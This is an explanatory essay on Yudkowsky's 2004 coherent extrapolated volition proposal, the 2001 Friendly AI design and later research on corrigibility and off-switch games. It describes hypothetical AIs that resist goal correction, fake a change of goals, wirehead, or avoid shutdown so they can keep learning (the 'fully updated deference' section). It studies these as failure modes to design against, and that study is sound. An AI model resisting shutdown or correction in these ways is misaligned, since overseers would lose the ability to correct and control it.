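# Why coherent extrapolated volition was proposed in 2004, and how it departed from the Friendly AI design of 2001

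## The two documents and the ideas they assume

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for the goal programmers should give to a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. The machine would first predict what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up farther together. It would then act where those predicted wishes strongly agree, which could include rewriting itself or replacing itself with something else.

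The proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) presents it as an update to one part of the design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The 2004 paper is 37 pages long in MIRI's edition, and the 2001 document is nearly 280. *Creating Friendly AI* uses "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, whether it is about as capable as a human or enormously more so. "Friendliness" is the objective that such an AI should pursue, as distinct from the engineering that makes the AI pursue it.

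### From an early belief to "Collective Volition"

Yudkowsky at first thought that a Friendly AI needed no moral design, in effect trusting intelligence to bring morality with it. He recalled in 2004 that at sixteen he made a huge philosophical blunder about how morality works, and concluded that he need only build a really powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He was twenty before he acknowledged that there was a problem. He then asked first what would happen if the programmers got the AI's goals wrong on the first try, and second how to build goals that people could still correct in a machine able to rewrite itself. This recollection comes from a passage where he faults other people's proposals for lacking any escape clause, but the 2001 text supports his account, since its main concern is recovery from programmers' errors.

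That text began in September 2000, when Yudkowsky broke off from a longer paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, to write what he expected to be a small companion piece. He released a draft for comment on 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). By then the piece had reached 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the paper. Most of the growth came that spring. The version history lists 187 kilobytes on 16 January, 437 on 21 March and 744 on 9 April. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), appeared on the website KurzweilAI.net on 3 May. Two weeks later he split the original paper in two and gave the Friendly AI half its own title. Version 1.0 came out on 15 June, together with guidelines in which the Institute recommended design features to other developers.

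The 2004 paper describes Yudkowsky's thinking as of May of that year, and it first circulated as "Collective Volition". Yudkowsky (2004), in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, used that name when he announced the essay on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The announcement directed readers to the SL4 Wiki. SL4 was an email list on which he and others discussed advanced AI. On 12 June 2004 Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Collective Volition*, answered a subscriber's question on the list and used the old name throughout. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel still used it in August 2005, when he suggested a modification to the scheme in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (Goertzel, 2005). Bill Hibbard used it that December, when he attacked the scheme in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005). Hibbard also quotes two of the paper's headings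 with "initial dynamics" where the surviving text has "initial dynamic", which suggests that someone later revised the wording.

Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky added a note calling it "already obsolete", because he had confused a first process for asking humankind what it wants with a sketch of a pleasant society to live in.

### One machine, rising fast

Both documents assume a seed AI, an AI designed to understand and rewrite its own code and so become more intelligent. Each improvement would make it better at making the next one. It could also add hardware, and its transistors would run far faster than neurons. In Yudkowsky's default scenario in 2001, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, about as quickly as the physical world allows. It would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute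 physical power over our world". He expected a Friendly AI to have this power without using it as a human dictator would.

He assumed a fast rise because he thought it was both the most likely course of events and the cautious assumption for a designer, even if a forecaster would call it reckless. He compared this to planning a toll bridge. Someone estimating the bridge's revenue is cautious to assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer is cautious to assume ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster expects AI to take months or years to go from human level to far beyond it, while a cautious designer prepares for this to take weeks or hours. The number of lives at stake also matters. An AI that runs a city's traffic could endanger a few million people and a superintelligence could endanger billions, so counting only lives, a 0.1 per cent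 chance of a superintelligence deserves as much weight as the certainty of a traffic AI.

The second reason matters because people disputed the first at the time. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, seemed to expect an AI that grew more intelligent slowly and kept working within a human economy. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, from October 2000, Yudkowsky hoped either to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely or to convince him that overdesigning for one made sense. Someone who thinks a rapid rise is improbable can still agree that it makes sense to overdesign for one.

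The assumption of a single system has no such fallback. Yudkowsky listed which assumptions make the designer's task harder, and he considered a lone AI easier than many diverse AIs, because one unfriendly system among millions could do severe damage. The lone, all-powerful seed AI is therefore a prediction, and a reader who rejects that prediction cannot keep the assumption as an engineering precaution.

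By 2004 Yudkowsky assumed this picture instead of arguing for it. He wrote of setting a superintelligence in motion before anyone else built a system that could do nothing except improve itself, and of failures that would fill the solar system. Hibbard found part of this hard to believe. He could not imagine a small institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government to true AI, and he expected the US government to take over the project if it did. That objection is about who gets there first. It leaves open whether the winner would hold the kind of power Yudkowsky described, and if so, the winner's choice of goal matters just as much.

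### Why the choice of goal looks final

In the 2001 design, a supergoal is something the AI wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it wants only because it leads to a supergoal. Suppose a woman opens her car door to get in, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to earn money. If we assume for simplicity that she wants money for its own sake, then money is her supergoal and each earlier step is a subgoal. If she loses her keys and takes the train instead, opening the car door immediately stops mattering to her.

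Each subgoal in such a chain gets its value from the goal it leads to, in proportion to the probability that it will lead there. Yudkowsky illustrated the rule with figures that we can apply to the commute. Suppose that driving to work is worth 14.81 units more to her than not driving, and that finding the keys gives an 83 per cent chance that she will drive. Finding the keys is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the value of driving to work falls to 10.06, the value of finding the keys falls to 8.35 without any further decision by her. New facts therefore correct subgoals automatically. But the supergoal does not get its value from any other goal in the chain, so new facts about roads and keys will never show that it was a mistake.

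The problem gets worse when someone tries to correct the supergoal from outside. An AI judges every option by its current supergoal, including the option of letting its programmers change that supergoal. With a different supergoal, its future self would act differently and achieve less by the present standard. *What is Friendly AI?* explains that an AI that takes its supergoals to be correct by definition will therefore resist the change. This hardly matters in a weak AI, because the programmers can overrule it. But if the AI's rise takes only hours, they may not notice the error in time, and they have no means of forcing a correction on a system with nearly absolute physical power. Yudkowsky told designers to allow for no unrecoverable errors in the first version to pass human level, whereas forecasters reassured themselves that somebody could always shut that version down.

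The conclusion depends on all of these assumptions. If the rise took decades, people could study a bad goal while the system was still weak enough to repair. If several systems of similar strength had to bargain with one another, no single goal would determine everything. And if the AI did not treat its supergoals as beyond question, it would not necessarily resist correction. Yudkowsky's 2001 design targeted this last assumption with a rule he called external reference semantics, under which the AI treats its stated supergoals as uncertain guesses about something outside itself. In 2004 he proposed an initial process that could replace itself, but he still thought there must come a point when the programmers make their last decision and the AI is "set irrevocably in motion".

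### Content, acquisition and structure

Despite these views, Yudkowsky spent most of his effort in 2001 on problems other than picking the right goal. He divided the work into three problems. Content is the problem of building an AI that makes a given decision correctly, acquisition is the problem of building one that can learn Friendliness, and structure is the problem of building one that wants to learn it.

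He mentions in passing the case of a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient at the patient's explicit and informed request. Whether that act is unfriendly is a question of content. An AI that could work out an answer from what people told it, and from their reasons, would have the means of acquisition. But it might have no interest in using them, just as a person can understand an objection and not care. Structure would make the AI look for mistakes in its present answer and welcome correction.

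Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably the hardest of these in absolute terms. But anyone who builds a general intelligence has to solve learning anyway, and an AI too limited to learn such things would also be too limited to need Friendliness. Structure was peculiar to Friendly AI, and other researchers would not solve it while working on something else. Since programmers were nearly certain to make errors, he wanted an AI that could recover from them. With such an AI, he thought, mistakes of content would be small risks. He supposed that someone who answered the AI's moral questions on gut instinct might end up with the same Friendly AI as a careful theorist, and he stressed the word "might". He called content a very small part of the whole design. His own provisional content was that the AI should do nothing to people against their will and should try to fulfil their requests.

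If the structure works, a poor first statement of the goal does little harm. If it fails, the AI keeps whatever goal content the programmers gave it, and the argument for finality applies fully.

### What the 2004 paper covers

The paper of 2004 is about content, the part that he had ranked so low, and its author was careful to say so. Yudkowsky was updating only the definition of Friendliness. He named three tasks that a Friendly AI project must complete:

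1. It must keep a well-specified goal stable while the system modifies itself. He considered this relatively straightforward in theory.
2. It must choose something nice for the AI to do. CEV is his answer to this task, which he placed midway in difficulty between the other two.
3. It must find a framework for the goal that does not automatically wipe out the human species. This he called the hard part.

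The hard part is writing down a goal that has the meaning the programmers intended, as two examples show. In the first, programmers build an AI to seek presses of a reward button, which users push when the AI pleases them, and it fills the solar system with ever larger numbers standing for total reward. In the second, they train an AI to make people smile, and it covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The programmers meant well in both cases, and choosing something better to wish for would not have prevented the failure.

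Yudkowsky's confidence about keeping a goal stable is hard to assess because he gave no argument for it in the paper. Hibbard complained in 2005 that the Institute had published no details of its plan to prove that a system's primary goal would persist as the system evolved.

Yudkowsky compared arguing over content to planning the victory party before winning the battle. He worried enough about the distraction to require a donation to the Institute from anyone who wanted to speculate on SL4 about what CEV would decide. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass lasting until the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Pointing out problems with the proposal remained free. He still thought the choice of content mattered, because a project that solved everything else could fail at that last step, as he believed most successful revolutions had.

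"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" leaves out the technical side of Friendly AI, as Yudkowsky states in its closing warnings. Much of the 2001 design is technical, including nearly everything under the heading of structure. So if a mechanism from 2001 does not appear in the 2004 paper, that alone is not evidence that he had abandoned it.

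## How the 2001 design let an AI treat its own goals as possibly wrong

Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers decide that G3 was a mistake. Before letting them delete G3, the AI compares the futures that would follow. A future in which it still pursues all three goals fulfils more of its current goals than one in which it pursues only G1 and G2, so it refuses. Yudkowsky gave this example in 2001 to show the resistance to correction described in the previous section. The AI would resist even if it had no survival instinct and no disagreement with the programmers. He noted a theoretical exception, in which an AI that wants only to grow might rationally give up that goal if someone would otherwise destroy it, although it would do better still to fake the change if it could get away with that.

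Subgoals cause no such trouble, since the AI can correct them as it learns new facts, as with the commuter who lost her keys. The AI can even foresee that such corrections will serve its goals. Suppose it pursues a subgoal S1 because S1 seems to lead to G1. Evidence against S1 will probably turn up only if S1 is useless, so a rule of dropping S1 when such evidence arrives already serves G1. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to work the same way, so the AI had to be uncertain of them.

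### Why "satisfy the programmer" fails as a patch

Yudkowsky wrote four short imaginary dialogues about what goes wrong if the AI is instead left certain of its goals and given a more agreeable top-level goal, such as satisfying the programmer. Each starts with a programmer telling an AI to love its mommy and daddy, which the AI takes to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

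In the first dialogue, the programmer protests that he meant something else by "love". The AI answers that revising its goals would make it less likely to fill the universe with copies of him, and it carries on.

In the second scenario, the AI has a higher goal of maximising the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system. It gives up the copies because they displease him, but then notices it could satisfy him far more by rewiring his brain and converting whole galaxies into satisfied brain matter. He objects that the things he is satisfied with are what matter, and that changing them defeats the purpose. The AI replies that he is dissatisfied now but soon won't be. The programmer can now correct the AI's idea of love, but he can't correct "satisfy the programmer", because the AI treats that higher goal as certain.

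The AI in the third dialogue understands that its goals should reflect what a sane programmer wants. It accepts the correction happily, but it has already transformed the American Midwest while they were talking. The AI in the fourth dialogue is the first to stop and think before acting. It recalls that it has got goals wrong before, and it reasons that a ten-second delay does little harm if it is right, whereas acting at once destroys the Midwest if it is wrong. It asks the programmer, who is horrified, and it then strengthens its habit of asking. An AI therefore needs to do more than tolerate correction, because the correction may come too late. These invented conversations illustrate what the design should achieve, but they are not evidence that a real system would behave this way.

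### A goal as a guess about something outside the AI

The fourth AI has the external reference semantics that Yudkowsky wanted. Its stated supergoals are guesses about Friendliness, just as a person's beliefs about the sky are guesses. An AI able to edit its own mind could change its concept of the sky from blue to green, but the sky would stay blue. The AI has to at least behave as if it understands that changing its supergoals would likewise not change what Friendliness is.

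He distinguished three ways in which an AI could represent what it is trying to do:

1. **The content of a concept.** The AI aims at whatever its concept number G0025, labelled "Friendliness", happens to contain. It can then replace the content with something easier to achieve and still count itself successful. This representation leads to self-deception, which he called wireheading: the indicator of success has replaced success.
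2. **A fixed description.** The AI aims at "fulfil requests, don't violate people's volitions" and so on, exactly as written. Editing the description no longer helps it to cheat, because it judges the edited future by the present wording. For the same reason it will fight off improvements by its programmers. This representation leads to resistance.
3. **An outside thing that the description approximates.** The AI aims at Friendliness itself, which, on the evidence so far, probably matches the description (he gave a figure of 92 per cent). Editing the description would not change Friendliness, so the AI gains nothing by cheating. A correction from the programmers is news about Friendliness, so the AI accepts it.

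Yudkowsky warned that simply attaching probabilities to the supergoals and letting certain events adjust them creates only an illusion of flexibility. Such a system is mathematically the same as one with several goals whose strengths change when those events occur, even if the designer calls the strengths probabilities. Unless the designer is very careful, the AI will end up pursuing the adjusting events themselves. If a button press raises the weight of a goal, for example, getting the button pressed may become the real goal, and the AI is again certain of it.

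The number counts as a probability only if it describes the AI's confidence about something. Other parts of the design, which trace people's moral judgements to their causes ("shapers"), cover what that something is and how programmers come to know about it. The simplest form of external reference semantics assumes that the programmers know about Friendliness and that what they type is evidence about it.

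### What a programmer's word is worth

A statement that a programmer types in for the AI to treat as evidence is a programmer affirmation. Yudkowsky worked through an example of how much one affirmation can change an AI's mind. The AI is wondering whether some action or outcome, X, is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds, in proportion to how likely it thinks each kind of world is. X is Friendly in 90,000 of them. The AI also has a view of how its programmer behaves. She usually says so when something is Friendly and almost never condemns it by mistake. She is more likely still to speak up when something is unFriendly, though she will occasionally approve it in error. His figures give this table:

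| | She says "X is Friendly" | She says "X is unFriendly" | She says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 72,100 | 9,009 | 18,891 | 100,000 |

The AI keeps only the worlds in the column that matches her response and discards the rest. If she says "X is Friendly", 72,100 worlds remain, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, so the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises from 90 per cent to 99.86 per cent. If she says "X is unFriendly", 9,009 worlds remain, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10 per cent to 99.90 per cent. If she says nothing, 18,891 worlds remain, and X is Friendly in 17,991 of them, or 95.24 per cent. Her silence is weak evidence that X is Friendly because she comments more reliably on bad things than on good ones.

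So an AI that is nine-to-one in favour of X will reverse its opinion after hearing one sentence. The programmers do not have to overpower it, and it needs no separate goal of obeying them. But the reversal depends heavily on how reliable the AI thinks the programmer is. In the table, she wrongly condemns a Friendly X in only 9 worlds out of 90,000, or one in 10,000. If the AI thought she made that mistake one time in a hundred, the 9 would become 900, and after her objection the AI would be 9,000 / 9,900, or about 91 per cent, sure that X was unFriendly. That would still be enough to stop it in most cases, but perhaps not if it thought X extremely valuable.

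### Why the AI would want to hear more

The AI in this example listens when someone speaks. It also needs a reason to keep the programmers able to speak, and Yudkowsky derived that reason from the uncertainty. Suppose that a plan has a 90 per cent chance of producing a future that fits the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. The plan then has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, chance of producing what is actually Friendly. (This ignores the chance that the plan turns out Friendly by luck although the description is wrong.)

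For most decisions, the AI's 90 per cent confidence in its description of the goal makes no difference. If it judges two plans by the same description, doubt about the description lowers both scores equally and the better plan stays better. The doubt matters when one of the plans affects what the AI will learn. A plan that cuts the programmers off leaves the AI with a description that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, whereas a plan that keeps them talking may let it find the error and act on a better description later.

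The AI can work out that asking the programmers is useful even if it doesn't know what its error might be. Suppose Friendliness could be either X or Y. Whichever it is, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. Asking therefore raises its chance of being right by 40 percentage points in either case. A more capable AI could skip the cases and reason generally that asking works whatever the answer is.

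Yudkowsky insisted that the value of learning must come from Friendliness itself and never from the AI's current description of it. If the AI judged futures by that description, one in which the programmers replaced the description would look like a loss, as the removal of G3 did, even if the change made the AI more likely to achieve what is really Friendly.

### When the programmers vouch for themselves

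In the example, the AI believes its programmer because it thinks she is reliable, but a young AI thinks so only because the programmers told it. Yudkowsky discussed this circular reasoning under the heading "Crisis of Bayesian Affirmation" and considered it harmless as long as the programmers' claim is true. If they say that the claims they make with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 times out of 100, and this is true, the AI is right to believe them.

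However, this circularity limits how much the AI can trust its programmers. Untrustworthy programmers would also call themselves trustworthy, so their saying so cannot remove a doubt that the AI acquired elsewhere. Suppose a mature AI reads about human nature on the internet and concludes there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that evolved biases led its programmers to overstate everything they told it. Their statements then cannot raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent unless it finds independent grounds for trusting them.

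Programmers cannot avoid this by claiming more confidence. If they claim 99 per cent confidence in each of a hundred statements and only 95 prove true, the AI will learn to treat their "99 per cent" as 95 per cent. Writing the claims into the source code without labelling them as anybody's opinion does not help either, since a seed AI will eventually realise who wrote the code. Yudkowsky took this as an argument against designs that rely on unbreakable prohibitions, because a sufficiently intelligent system can always ask why it should trust whoever imposed them.

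An honest mistake by the programmers need not do much harm. If they were wrong about one moral question, they may still have been right about how to detect errors, and the AI can use those methods to check the rest of what they taught it. A deliberate lie is much worse because the motive behind it could have affected everything they taught. People who lie about one question have a motive to lie about the methods that would expose them, and above all about whether the AI can trust them. If the AI caught its programmers in a lie about something basic to its goals, and then in further lies to protect that one, nearly everything they had taught it could become suspect. What happened next would depend on how much it had learned about Friendliness from other sources. A footnote in *Creating Friendly AI* adds that the AI might still consult that document if the Singularity Institute had no part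 in the deception.

Yudkowsky hoped that an AI in this position might already be intelligent enough to cope, might have practised on imagined crises (exercises he called wisdom tournaments), and might be able to judge the causes behind its own design, which he called causal validity semantics. He also advised programmers to tell the AI the truth.

### Deference with an end date

In June 2002 a correspondent on the SL4 list asked how the theory might fail, and Yudkowsky replied with another imaginary conversation. In it, a programmer tells an AI called Aileen that if her programmers react to her plans with horror, she should assume they are right, even if her own reasoning seems to leave no room for a mistake. Wrongly overruling them may be an error that nobody can undo, whereas if she wrongly sides with them, she can probably recover by noticing the mistake and raising it later. Aileen then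 deduces a safeguard of her own, which is that if the programmers start contradicting their earlier advice about how to recognise mistakes just to win her agreement, they are more likely to be the ones in error.

Aileen asks whether the rule will hold indefinitely. The programmer says no, but tells her to keep to it a little longer than she might think necessary. In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might eventually refuse to let its programmers switch off nine-tenths of its Friendliness content for a test. So he had always expected the deference to end, and he wanted it to last through what he called the AI's childhood. He was "tentatively ready" to call the design structurally inescapable, since anything he could imagine going wrong should also look wrong to an AI that knew he was fallible. This plan works only if the AI has the right answer, or is sure to reach it, by the time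 it stops deferring.

### The objection from fully updated deference

Later work put a similar idea into mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, considered a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot has a plan worth some amount U to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. A perfectly rational human stops the plan only if U is negative. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

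Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }.

By waiting, the robot expects to gain the first term compared with switching itself off, and to avoid the harm in the second term compared with acting at once. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, since the human will allow the plan only if it is good, so Δ is 4. If the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so Δ falls to 0.1. If the human decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is still better for the unsure robot (5 against 2), but the confident robot expects 8.9 from waiting and 9.8 from acting, so it acts without waiting.

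Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a more realistic model, in which people err less often when more is at stake. Their example was a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also found that designers cannot just make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful. They acknowledged that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

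The "problem of fully updated deference" is the general version of that concession. An article of that name on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, describes an AI that considers three utility functions, or ways of scoring outcomes, equally likely to be the true one. The AI starts to pursue the first, U1, and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that U1 is wrong and that U2 and U3 are now equally likely. It could carry on with U1, switch to U2 or U3, pursue a compromise between those two, or shut down and leave matters to the humans. If the compromise would achieve half of what is possible under either function, while the humans, who know which is correct, would achieve 60 per cent under it, the AI prefers to shut down, even though it is far more capable than they are.

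But the AI has a sixth option, which is to avoid the shutdown, learn from the humans and everything else whether U2 or U3 is correct, and then pursue that one with its full ability. If this would achieve 95 per cent, it is clearly better by the AI's standards than letting the humans achieve 60 per cent. An AI that expects to be in this position later also has a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has learned anything.

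Arbital explains that making the AI believe it can never find out which function is correct would not block the sixth option. The AI defers only if it thinks that the humans will act in a way that suits the true function, and if they do, it can learn the true function by watching them. If it could learn nothing from their behaviour, it would have no reason to think that they would do better than the AI itself. An AI with doubts that no observation can settle will average over the possible functions and behave as if it had one fixed goal.

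This objection bears on the 2001 design because, although external reference semantics lets programmers correct the AI's description of Friendliness, the AI also needs a rule for turning evidence into a description. If that rule is wrong and the AI is certain of it, the AI has the same reason to protect the rule as the AI at the start of this section had to protect G3. Yudkowsky saw part of this danger in 2001, when he warned that the events that adjust a supergoal could become the supergoal. Causal validity semantics was his attempt to keep even the design open to question. Any such attempt still faces a hard question from Arbital, which is why an AI that took the programmers' alarm as evidence of a flaw in its reasoning would not just update on that evidence and then trust its reasoning again.

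Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response by Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Russell had helped develop the off-switch game.

### Replies, and the state of the question

In an exchange with Yudkowsky printed in the same article, Russell answered that the AI in the objection ends up certain of a terrible goal, which could only happen if its designers had initially given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that if the AI's list lacked the true goal but included a very close one, so that people got 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they would probably still be much better off than on their own. He also questioned the sixth option, because staying switched on to gather evidence is itself an action. If it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources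 or blocking a railway line, the AI should announce it and wait for permission, as it would for any other such action.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI does not have to become certain before it stops asking. It will stop once it expects the downsides of getting more evidence to outweigh the benefits, and it can foresee this. He thought that by then, any learning rule anyone knew how to state would have settled on something far from what people actually value. If someone did find a rule that reached the right answer, nobody would need to correct the resulting AI, but it still would not let anyone do so. Astral Codex Ten did not take a side and treated the central question as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody could correct.

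That seems right, and it explains why the objection troubles some people more than others. Anyone confident that the AI will learn correctly loses little when its deference ends, because the AI will then be acting on the right goal, much as Yudkowsky intended in 2002. But people want an AI that accepts correction largely because they lack this confidence. External reference semantics protects well against mistakes that the AI's way of learning can detect, but it may only postpone the conflict if the way of learning is itself mistaken. Russell's point about near misses does not settle this, since nobody has shown that a small error in the learning rule would make people lose only a small part of what they value.

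Another hope comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested that an AI that accepts correction would prefer to build successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it understood those preferences imperfectly. On this view, the AI does not need a full account of what people value before it can work towards improving itself. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Christiano to dispute how others use his idea. His suggestion starts from an AI that already accepts correction, so it does not show that uncertainty would lead an AI to accept it.

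Recent work has mostly added conditions that must hold for uncertainty to lead to deference. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an uncertain AI might not defer because it might not value learning, or because it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The second reason is close to the worry about a wrong learning rule. Garber et al. (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that when a human and an AI each know things the other doesn't, letting them communicate through a limited channel can make the AI defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) is more favourable to uncertainty. It proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. This shows that uncertainty is necessary, but doesn't show that it is sufficient.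 In *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference also depends on the AI's uncertainty being well calibrated and on the human's interventions being a reasonably good guide to the true goal.

Other researchers have sought a different basis for accepting shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to run for longer or shorter, which would remove its reason to resist an early shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate utilities and claims that these guarantee the agent will accept correction in a version of the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) drops uncertainty about human preferences and examines when a human with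 limited time should step in. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty but, as its title indicates, adds incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

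## Where the 2001 design expected correct moral answers to come from

An AI that treats its programmers' statements as evidence about Friendliness will eventually ask how the programmers know. Without an answer, it can correct only the mistakes they notice and report, and it has no guidance when they are absent. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI learn what causes people's moral judgements as well as the judgements themselves. It could then predict what people would say about a new case, and sometimes work out why they were wrong about an old one. He meant even this as an interim answer that the AI could later revise.

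### Vehicle 4,145

Suppose that programmers teach an AI to run a city's traffic, and that its goal is something Yudkowsky called Travelness. They never give it a general rule. They tell it that Travelness means getting vehicle 4,383 to its destination at 40 miles per hour, then that the same goes for vehicle 4,384, and so on for about four thousand vehicles. Vehicle 4,145 then turns up, and a falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they can say anything about it. The AI could still form an expectation in any of three ways:

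1. It can predict that the programmers would have said "40 miles per hour". If Travelness stays the same from one day to the next, what they would have said tomorrow is evidence about what is right today.
2. It can look for the shortest description that fits the known cases. People do this when they see a grid of 10,000 letters, all of them C except for one D, and wonder what caused the D.
3. It can study the programmers. A brain scan might show that all their statements came from one thought about vehicles in general, and that thought would itself be evidence about Travelness.

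Even a weak expectation can affect what the AI does. If there is a 10 per cent chance that Travelness is stable over time and a 10 per cent chance that the programmers would have said 40 miles per hour, the AI gives sending the vehicle off at that speed a hundredth of the usual priority. It still sends the vehicle if it has no reason not to.

The AI also becomes slightly harder to mislead. If a programmer says, with only 0.001 per cent confidence, that vehicle 4,145 should travel at 39 miles per hour, the AI will still think 40 more likely, as it would if she had said 40. Yudkowsky called this "convergence", meaning that a system makes the same choice from different starting conditions. He acknowledged that this was a tiny amount of independence, and that everything the AI believed about Travelness still came from the programmers' earlier statements.

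So far the AI has only learned to extend a pattern. If the programmers were wrong about the first four thousand vehicles, it will be wrong about the next one too. To correct their mistake, it has to know why they chose 40.

### Why people reject a rule about surnames

Yudkowsky expected his readers to instantly reject the idea that a request should count for half as much if it comes from someone whose surname ends in "p". He looked for the causes of this reaction.

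They would reject it first because they could see no reason for it. People expect a decision to have a cause, just as they expect a physical event to have one. Anyone without this expectation would be easy to exploit, since she would hand over all her money to a stranger who admitted there was no reason to.

The proposer then argues that she is a human being whose wishes matter, and that she will suffer if she has to live with these people as equals. Her listeners reply that all people count equally, and that this principle outweighs her distress. She tries again, claiming that people with such surnames give 90 per cent of all mime performances and deserve what they get. This is partly a factual claim, which anyone can check. It also links the exceptional treatment to something exceptional about those people.

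Yudkowsky called the demand for such a link moral symmetry. He considered it a tendency in human thinking, distinct from the moral principle that all people count equally. He thought the tendency came from the way people think about causes, and from a long evolutionary history of persuading others and resisting persuasion. John Doe will not persuade Sally Smith by telling her to look out for John Doe. He has to find reasons that would count for anybody, so people argue about morality much as they argue about facts.

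So the surname rule fails because it conflicts with an explicit principle and depends on a doubtful factual claim. It also violates moral symmetry and the underlying expectation that everything has a cause. Each of these influences on the listeners is a shaper, a cause that produces moral conclusions or changes other shapers.

An AI that understands shapers can correct mistakes that its programmers have not noticed. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two factions, Dexters and Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but Dexters believe that driving on the right causes fewer, and Sinisters believe that driving on the left does. Suppose a Dexter tells an AI that driving on the right is Friendly. An AI with only external reference semantics can treat this as probably true and wait for a correction, which the Dexter will never send. An AI that also understands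 shapers can discover that he wants fewer accidents, check the accident figures and, if they favour the left, conclude that driving on the left is Friendly.

Shapers also support or discredit one another. People tend to approve of a moral idea that spread through open argument and to distrust one that spread through hatred or fear. Above all, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to discard rationalisation, the human habit of choosing a conclusion and finding reasons afterwards. He argued that this habit had allowed evolution to give people very unselfish principles, because people could profess them without acting on them. Without rationalisation, he suggested, some of these principles would make people total altruists 99.9 per cent of the time. An AI would not rationalise unless someone built it to, so it could adopt the principles and follow them. He gave no data for the percentage, and the argument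 works only if the AI starts out believing that altruism is good and rationalisation is bad.

### Reasons the programmers cannot give

A programmer may feel sure that something is a bad idea without knowing all her reasons. She can then mark her judgement with an anchor to show the AI that it had causes she has not fully listed. The anchor refers to whatever was going on in her mind when she made the judgement. This is a matter of physical fact, so the AI can investigate it, usually by questioning her or by reasoning from what it knows about people. A superintelligence could in theory scan her brain.

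Suppose a programmer forbids an action and defends the ban with a fallacious argument. An AI that knew only her stated reason would then have no grounds for the ban. An AI with an anchor would consider that she might have a sound reason she never put into words, and would look for it. Anchors therefore deal with valid reasons that programmers leave unstated, whereas Dexter's case required only correcting a false belief behind what he said.

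Anchors are easy to misuse. When a programmer uses one to mark an action as desirable, the AI must look for her actual reasons, or it may accept any clever argument that favours the action. Yudkowsky also warned nervous programmers against putting anchors everywhere. The AI would correctly trace the anchors to their nervousness, and if it had independent reasons to think the nervousness was misplaced, it would discount all the anchors at once.

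### When the design itself is wrong

Shapers and anchors help little if the mistake lies in the design that uses them, or if the designers never thought of including them. Yudkowsky intended causal validity semantics to cover these cases. The AI treats its own code as the result of a chain of causes that runs back through the programmers' keystrokes and intentions to whatever influenced their thinking. It then looks for errors in that chain.

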